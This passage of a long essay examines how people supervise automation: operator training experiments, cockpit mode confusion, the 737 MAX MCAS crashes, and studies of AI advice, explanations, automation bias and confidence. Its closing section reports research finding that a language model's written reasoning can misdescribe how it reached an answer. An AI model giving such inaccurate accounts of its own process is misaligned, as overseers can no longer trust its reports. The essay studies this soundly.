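3. If the main accumulator's light is off, use the secondary one, and report a fault if the phasers don't fire.

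These rules ignore commands to use a particular accumulator, but an operator could follow them without ever seeing the diagram. Whoever wrote them would need the diagram or a great many trials, and it would help to understand the mechanism. Laritz's rules for the closed box of resistors came from trials of single faults and became much less reliable when two faults occurred together.

An operator who doesn't know the reason for a rule may not notice when it no longer applies. If the main accumulator's bulb has burnt out, the second rule will never apply, and someone following the list will report a fault whenever the secondary accumulator fails. Someone who knows that the light only indicates the accumulator's state may think of trying the main accumulator anyway.

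Embrey proposes recording the strategies that experienced staff use and building the training around them, with simulators for practice. Jonassen and Hung (2006), in *Learning to Troubleshoot*, conclude that traditional courses in theory and in specific procedures have both failed to teach troubleshooting skills that transfer to other problems. Teaching the two together does not guarantee such skills, since the people in PLANT who learned principles, procedures and the links between them diagnosed unfamiliar faults no better than the other participants.

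A wrong account of the mechanism can also do harm. Even with the phaser diagram on display, a couple of students thought the selector switched on an accumulator, when it only connected the accumulator to the phasers. Larger systems create more opportunities for such misunderstandings. Kieras and Bovair warn that a mechanism may be so complex that learning it brings no advantage.

The results therefore favour teaching operators procedures and diagnostic rules first, along with a simple map of how the controls, instruments and main parts are connected. Teaching every operator deeper theory is harder to justify, but operators should be able to reach at least one person who knows it, because someone has to write new rules when the old ones fail.

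### Small machines and student operators

The control panel had four lights, and its hidden parts either worked or did not. A student could learn a complete and correct account of it in about 20 minutes. Real plants have parts that wear out gradually, sensors that drift, and controllers that compensate for a fault until they no longer can. The experiments cannot show whether knowing the connections helps more or less in such a plant. It may help less because the connections are harder to trace, or more because trial and error is slow and dangerous.

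Many of the participants were students who practised for a few hours at most. Professional operators have years to connect theory with experience, so a principle that was useless to a beginner in PLANT might help someone who has seen its effects many times. The groups were also small. When students had to discover the control panel's procedures for themselves, Kieras and Bovair had five in each group and Kieras's follow-up had five or ten, although the differences were large both times. In PLANT, the lack of a difference between groups does not prove that the principles had no effect.

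These experiments also tested knowledge of the process more than knowledge of the computer that controls it. Sheridan distinguished the two, and thought the operator needed an internal picture of the process. The students with the phaser diagram had that picture, but they pressed every button themselves and had no computer decisions to monitor or overrule. Dzindolet and colleagues studied students who could rely on a machine's judgement, but explained to them only why the aid might err. They did not test whether a fuller account of how the aid reached its answers would have helped the students recognise the wrong ones.

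## Cockpit automation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising computers. Unlike the students at the phaser panel, they have years of training, but hardly any have read the software that flies the aircraft. They learn what it does from manuals, simulators and experience, and for the rest they rely on the engineers who designed it and the authorities who approved it.

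### One control with several effects

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Caps Lock, for example, determines whether a key types a small letter or a capital. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a rate or an angle of descent on the same display. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as an angle of 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, 2.5 degrees means losing about 620 feet a minute, so a pilot who overlooks the mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

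Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route from shortly after take-off to landing. The system had at least five modes for changing altitude, each with its own rules, and it could switch modes without a command from the pilot. For example, if a pilot asked for too steep a climb, the aircraft lost speed, and the system switched to a mode that maintained speed instead of the requested rate of climb.

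Rosenkrans (2008), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, quotes a definition of mode confusion that covers two problems. A crew may think the system is in one mode when it is in another, or they may not fully understand what it does in a particular mode.

Mode confusion contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had chosen earlier, so the selection also put it into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by losing height. Sarter and Woods think he did not realise how close he was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to watch for a change of mode. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

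### What experienced pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had experienced trouble may have been more likely to reply. A simulator study partly avoided this problem by putting every participant in the same difficult situations.

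Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the twenty had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse on unusual tasks.

| Task | What the pilot had to know | Result |
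|---|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | Below 64 knots the automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 disconnected it without prompting |
| Predict the mode labels during the take-off run | Two labels appear, one after the other | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Leave the automatic approach mode close to the runway | Three methods work | 3 knew all three, and 7 knew none |
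| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet, with the automatic throttle armed | 5 of 20 knew the altitude |

During the final approach, the experimenters also switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

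The pilots mostly lacked knowledge of what the automation would do, rather than of its internal mechanism. One of the four who disconnected the automatic throttle thought this was standard procedure and did not know what would have happened if he had left it connected. Following that rule would have worked as well as the other three pilots' understanding of the consequences.

Some pilots had the right knowledge but did not use it. Three of those who had forgotten the automatic throttle realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about it. Others had been unaware of the gap in their knowledge, and one remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes. Experience did help in more common situations. Nine of the fourteen experienced pilots knew what the system does when a climb is too steep, while none of the six trainees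 did.

The pilots answered a question about an aborted take-off rather than performing one, and two suggested holding the levers back by hand, which might have been enough. Twenty volunteers are too few to estimate a reliable percentage for all pilots. But the study shows that experienced professionals can operate a machine well every day without knowing what it will do in an emergency.

### Bainbridge's argument

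Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to produce this result in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, so these are likely to be the awkward ones. The designer may also have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

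The operator also has to watch the automation and take over if it fails. But people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. The designer can add an alarm, but someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. If the computer uses more information than a person can process in the time available, the operator cannot check its decisions and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

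Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge applied this both to physical control and to knowledge, which people recall more easily when they use it often. An operator who has only been watching also needs time to work out the process's present state and where it is heading, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite the lack of practice.

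More reliable automation gives pilots less practice at taking over. Suppose a pilot makes 400 flights a year and the automation fails once in every 100. The pilot takes over four times a year. If engineers reduce failures to one in 10,000 flights, the pilot takes over once in 25 years. Emergencies become far rarer, but the pilot is much less prepared for each one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

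She also noticed that the first supervisors of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. The same could happen in any job where people start by supervising a machine, including programming.

### Which flying skills decay

Bainbridge's argument implies that pilots of highly automated aircraft will fly badly without the automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in automated aircraft. Each had a copilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice.

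The pilots had retained their hand-eye skills well. Only two even sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows how to move the controls, turned off. During the arrival, the pilots still stayed on course in 47 of 48 attempts without these aids, and their speed and altitude errors were not significantly more frequent than with the autopilot on. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing, a busier part of the flight.

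The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All had learned to do this early in their careers, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. They had lost the habit of checking where they were and what came next.

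Casner and colleagues then introduced faults in the instruments and turned off the system that normally warns of them. All 16 pilots noticed that their altimeter was lagging, but five did not compare it with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stick shaker went off. The stick shaker rattles the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, or stall. Half the pilots set it off at least four times before they sorted out the problem.

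Bainbridge was therefore more right about thinking than about handling the controls. Casner and colleagues noted a similar difference in a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which the pilots had not flown at all for four months. In their own experiment, Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulated flight made more navigation errors. Those pilots may have lost the skill because they stopped following the computer's work on ordinary flights, or people who are easily distracted may navigate worse anyway. Nobody had tested the 16 pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the experiment could not measure how much skill each had lost.

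Practicing with puzzling instrument readings in their airlines' regular training did not help the pilots either. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The crews of two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners later faced an unfamiliar failure. A false reading set off the stick shaker, and software that most pilots had never heard of pushed the nose down.

### What MCAS did

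The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward on the wings, which affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high.

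MCAS did this by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also turn it, usually with electric switches on the control wheel, to hold the nose up or down without constant effort. They call this trimming. For quicker changes, they push or pull the control column, which moves a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. If the stabiliser turns far enough, even a hard pull on the column cannot make up for it.

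MCAS acted only if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was high. A single activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches, but it acted again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, and MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight and keep doing so as long as the reading stayed high.

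MCAS also changed what a familiar control did. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from trimming the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for manoeuvres in which the pilot would already be pulling back, so the software had to bypass this safeguard. This created the conditions for mode confusion, and the manuals did not tell pilots about the new mode. Pilots could still disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches beside the throttle levers, but they would then have to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

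### Lion Air

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker operated throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew had never heard of MCAS, but they saw that the stabiliser was moving when it should not have been, and turned off its motor with the cutout switches. They then completed the flight. They reported several faults afterwards but did not mention the stick shaker or their use of the switches.

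A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, as Lion Air flight 610, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again. The captain's altimeter showed 340 feet while the first officer's showed 570, and their airspeed readings also disagreed. The crew began the checklist for unreliable airspeed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly countered it with the electric trim. He then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter trim inputs did not fully counter MCAS. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board (AP, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019).

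*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the loss of control to the faulty sensor, which was the only source of data for an undisclosed system. The crew did not recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a checklist that would have led them to the cutout switches. An alert that warns when the two sensors disagree might have helped the mechanics find the fault, but it did not work on this aircraft.

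The stabiliser's movement was also easy to misinterpret. The trim wheels beside the pilots' knees turn whenever it moves, but on a 737 they often turn in normal flight because another system makes small automatic adjustments. A pilot had to notice that this movement was larger than usual and kept recurring, while the stick shaker rattled and air traffic controllers talked on the radio.

### After the bulletin

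On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could make the stabiliser push the nose down during manual flight. The bulletin listed the likely warnings and told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser checklist. It did not name MCAS, but a message to airlines a few days later did. Ethiopian Airlines said it had briefed its pilots.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the loss of Ethiopian flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Seconds later, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one read about 15. The captain's stick shaker started, and his airspeed and altitude displays began to read too low. The autopilot engaged on his third attempt and stayed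 on for 32 seconds.

Once the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, to 2.1 units. The take-off setting had been 5.6, where 4 is neutral and lower numbers mean nose down. The captain pulled back on the control column with more than 90 pounds of force and used the electric trim, but five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS acted again. The first officer then called for the cutout switches, and the crew stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser less than a minute after it first acted. When MCAS sent a third command, the stabiliser did not move.

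The pilots had not reversed the automatic trim. The stabiliser was still only a little above 2 units, and with the motor off they had to move it by hand. The first officer tried the trim wheel and said it was not working. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the faster the aircraft went, the harder the air pressed on the tail and the harder the wheel was to turn.

About two and a half minutes later, the crew made two brief inputs with the electric trim, and the stabiliser moved, so they had evidently turned the motor back on. This also allowed MCAS to use it. Five seconds after the last input, the software moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1. In 3.5 seconds the nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it, and a pull of 110 pounds could not raise it. The recording ended five minutes after the sensor had failed, and everyone on board died.

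### Knowing, recognising and stopping

| Crew | Had anyone told them of the function? | Did they recognise the problem? | Could they stop it and recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta | No | Yes, after repeated movements of the stabiliser | Yes, with the cutout switches and the hand wheel |
| Lion Air 610 | No | They opposed each movement but did not identify a runaway stabiliser | The switches were available, but they did not use them |
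| Ethiopian 302 | The bulletin had described its effects | Yes, in less than a minute | The switches stopped it, but the crew could not trim the aircraft again by hand |

The Denpasar crew could respond to MCAS without knowing it existed, because they only had to recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not and use a checklist written with other causes in mind. Boeing's case for leaving MCAS out of the manual relied on the same idea, that a pilot can deal with a symptom without knowing its cause. The next morning's flight, Lion Air 610, showed how unreliable that was. A description of MCAS would have given its crew a reason to connect the stick shaker with the stabiliser's movement, though nobody can say whether they would have done so in time.

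The Ethiopian crew did make the connection, so the bulletin may have helped. But besides knowing which switches to use, they needed to restore the trim electrically before turning off the motor, or keep the speed low enough to turn the trim wheel by hand. The bulletin mentioned in a note after the main instructions that pilots could use electric trim first, but a crew reading it at a desk could easily miss how much depended on that step.

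Investigators disagree about how far the crew were responsible. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS and its false input. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that they had paid too little attention to human performance. A crew that had reduced power and trimmed for longer would have had a better chance. But the stick shaker was warning the captain that the aircraft was flying too slowly, and a pilot who believes that will not want to reduce power. In Casner's simulator, professional pilots who expected problems also had trouble when the airspeed readings were false.

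### Relying on engineers

No pilot can check all the software in an airliner, so pilots rely on certification. The manufacturer's engineers work out how each system could fail and what would happen if it did. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. Under American guidance, a "major" failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one about once in a billion. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the analysis or delegates parts of the review to the manufacturer's staff. It also approves the flight manual and the training.

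A pilot can fly safely without having heard of a component, as long as the engineers judge its risks correctly and tell pilots about any failure they will have to handle. The engineers behind MCAS misjudged its risks and did not tell pilots about a failure they would have to handle.

Boeing's engineers assumed that a pilot would notice unwanted movement of the stabiliser and begin to correct it within about three seconds, then use the cutout switches if it continued. On that basis they classed a false activation in normal flight as major, and accepted a design that depended on one sensor. Their simulator tests of this assumption moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the stick shaker and other warnings that a false sensor reading would cause. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong, although it followed industry guidelines.

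Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual. It expected the function to work in the background, in conditions that airline pilots would rarely meet. It also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without new simulator training, which saved airlines money. The engineers were therefore counting on pilots to handle an MCAS failure, even though pilots expected the engineers to tell them about any failure they would have to handle.

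The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn believed that MCAS operated only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing had since extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the change. Prosecutors charged one of them with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

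A pilot who read the software would have learned that MCAS used only one sensor. That fact would have helped little in flight, where the pilot mainly needed to know what MCAS did and how to stop it. It mattered far more to the people approving the design, because they could have required a second sensor. Pilots could do without understanding the mechanism only if the people who did understand it asked what would happen when the sensor failed, and tested their answer on pilots facing all the resulting warnings at once.

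After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. It also revised the manuals and the training. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly passengers again from November 2020, and required pilots to practise dealing with MCAS in a simulator first.

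## AI advice and the value of explanations

After the 737 MAX accidents, engineers could read the MCAS software and explain why it had moved the stabiliser, but nobody can do this for most answers from a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. These models now advise doctors, lawyers and the general public. This is roughly level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one option and the person decides whether to follow it and carries it out. Users have to judge each answer without help from anyone who knows how the model produced it. Developers have tried to make up for this by having the model explain its answers, state how confident it is, or write out its reasoning.

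### What the makers know

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, so that these predictions fit real text better. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for. An engineer can point to the line in a cruise control's program that turns an error in speed into a throttle movement, but a language model has no comparable line that handles contract law. Many of the weights that help it answer a legal question also help it write a recipe.

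Interpretability researchers try to work out what training has produced inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how parts of one model influenced each other. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components representing Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they swapped in the components for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is knowledge of mechanism, because it predicts what will happen when someone changes a part. But the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyse.

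At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to partial methods that help with specific problems. Such methods may help a developer find a particular fault, but they don't yet help a doctor decide whether to believe an AI's answer.

### A model that people could read

If opacity is the problem, people should find it easier to supervise a model whose workings they can see in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

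The simplest version of the model used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot of floor area to a fixed starting figure. Some people saw this arithmetic and others saw only the price. A second version used eight features, again with the arithmetic visible or hidden. For nearly all the apartments, the two versions gave the same price after rounding, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

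In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the arithmetic of a two-feature model were best at guessing the model's prediction. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because people's own estimates were less accurate than the model's.

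One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. People who could see the arithmetic corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown its arithmetic no longer did worse than the others. The fourth tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people shown the arithmetic did worse again. With it, both groups corrected more of the model's error and did about equally well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

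Knowing the mechanism did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much the model added for each bathroom. Likewise, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor had mattered more to the people approving the design than to pilots. The participants were laypeople paid a flat amount regardless of how well they did, so an experienced estate agent might have made better use of the model's arithmetic.

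### Explanations and wrong advice

Most AI systems are too complicated to show in full, so developers explain individual answers instead. By 2020, several experiments had found that such explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues questioned this evidence in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together about 75%. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them tell when the AI is wrong.

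Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They ran three tasks with 1,626 users: judging whether beer reviews were favourable, judging whether book reviews were, and answering logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's answer did not raise the score, which was 88%.

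Explanations gave no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence alone in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues had found a similar pattern when people searched for camouflaged soldiers, as an explanation increased reliance on both good and bad aids.

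Language models can write explanations that are far more fluent than highlighted words. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the advice is correct in 80 cases out of 100, these figures imply that explanations would lead to nearly four more correct decisions in those 80 cases and about half a correct decision fewer in the other 20. People would make more correct decisions overall without getting better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

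*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study also used LSAT questions, with answers and explanations from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60%, and assigned 20 people to each kind of help.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the correct answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
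|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong, which general persuasiveness cannot explain. The explanations were also the only kind of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60%. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, and the groups were small, with 20 people each.

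Explanations did not improve people's accuracy on visual puzzles that asked them to find the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence increased only after they saw the explanation.

These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easier than doing the task alone. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step with the text. Checking a paragraph about rotating shapes may take as much work as solving the puzzle. In terms of the dairy calculation, an explanation is useful if it makes a check easier or more likely to catch an error.

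Checkability cannot fully explain the benefit, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found none. The results may differ because ChatGPT-5 writes explanations that are easier to check than earlier ones, or because of the choice of questions.

### Citations that seem to fit

A model can make its answers easier to check by citing sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

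The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When doctors had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. But the pattern makes sense, because an irrelevant citation can make people suspicious, while one that seems to fit can lead them to stop looking for mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research which found that sources can help people reject wrong answers from language models. That finding is compatible with this result if those sources visibly failed to support the answers.

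A more detailed display may change how much people trust a model without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that set out the evidence for a model's answer claim by claim. With this interface, people trusted the model less but relied on its answers about as much. Some had little time to edit the answers, so they may have noticed problems they didn't fix. Lee and See described the same kind of gap between trust and reliance in people's use of older machines.

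### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

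*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate that looks much lower. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to switch between a right and a wrong answer 67 times, and 38 of those switches, about 7% of all assessments, were from right to wrong. This rate is not directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert, while the mammogram figures cover only cases with wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent in the pathology study, but it made the resulting errors larger.

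The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. If approving a suggestion took one click and correcting it took two minutes, people would therefore be more likely to accept mistakes, however well they understood the system.

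In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

If a person can recognise an AI's mistakes and the AI can correct the person's, the two together should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments to test this. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 is considered medium.

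On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 90% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, compared with 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for that judgement.

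Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to search for and read the papers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results combined | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
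| Person with AI, compared with person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

The newer models have not changed the overall pattern. The finding on explanations may not be a real revision, because it concerns gains over people working alone, the comparison that Bansal and colleagues criticised. Explanations could produce such gains by getting people to accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without them in other ways. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and humans checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each step.

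Medical trials show the same difficulty. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

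These trials do not show that hospitals should remove the doctor. A written case already contains the facts that a doctor would have to obtain from a patient, and the trials provide little evidence about what happens when a case is unlike those tested. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. People in that role have to spot the errors of a system that may be better at the task than they are.

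### How confident the model is

A person can use advice without understanding its source if they know how likely it is to be right. Language models calculate a probability for each possible answer, which could help users judge this. The probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Users normally see only the text, and have to infer from its wording how much to believe it.

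In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities in two ways. What they call the calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's real accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

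People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's probability, so that an uncertain answer opened with a phrase expressing doubt, both gaps narrowed.

The study probably exaggerates how much people overestimate a model in everyday use. The researchers deliberately picked questions across the whole range of confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who mostly ask easier questions would be right to expect better accuracy. The models are also old now. Still, the effect of length suggests that people can mistake a thorough-looking answer for a reliable one.

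A calibrated probability would be more useful than the dairy operator's error rate, because it gives a separate estimate for each case. Some participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues used the AI's confidence this way, accepting its answer when its confidence was above a threshold such as 85%. But in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. Probabilities also tend to be least trustworthy on unfamiliar kinds of question, where nobody has checked them against results.

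### How far written reasoning reflects the cause

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, even though it reads like an account of how the model reached it. The model produces it one word after another, as it does any other text.

Lindsey and colleagues found that their model added 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When they asked it how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

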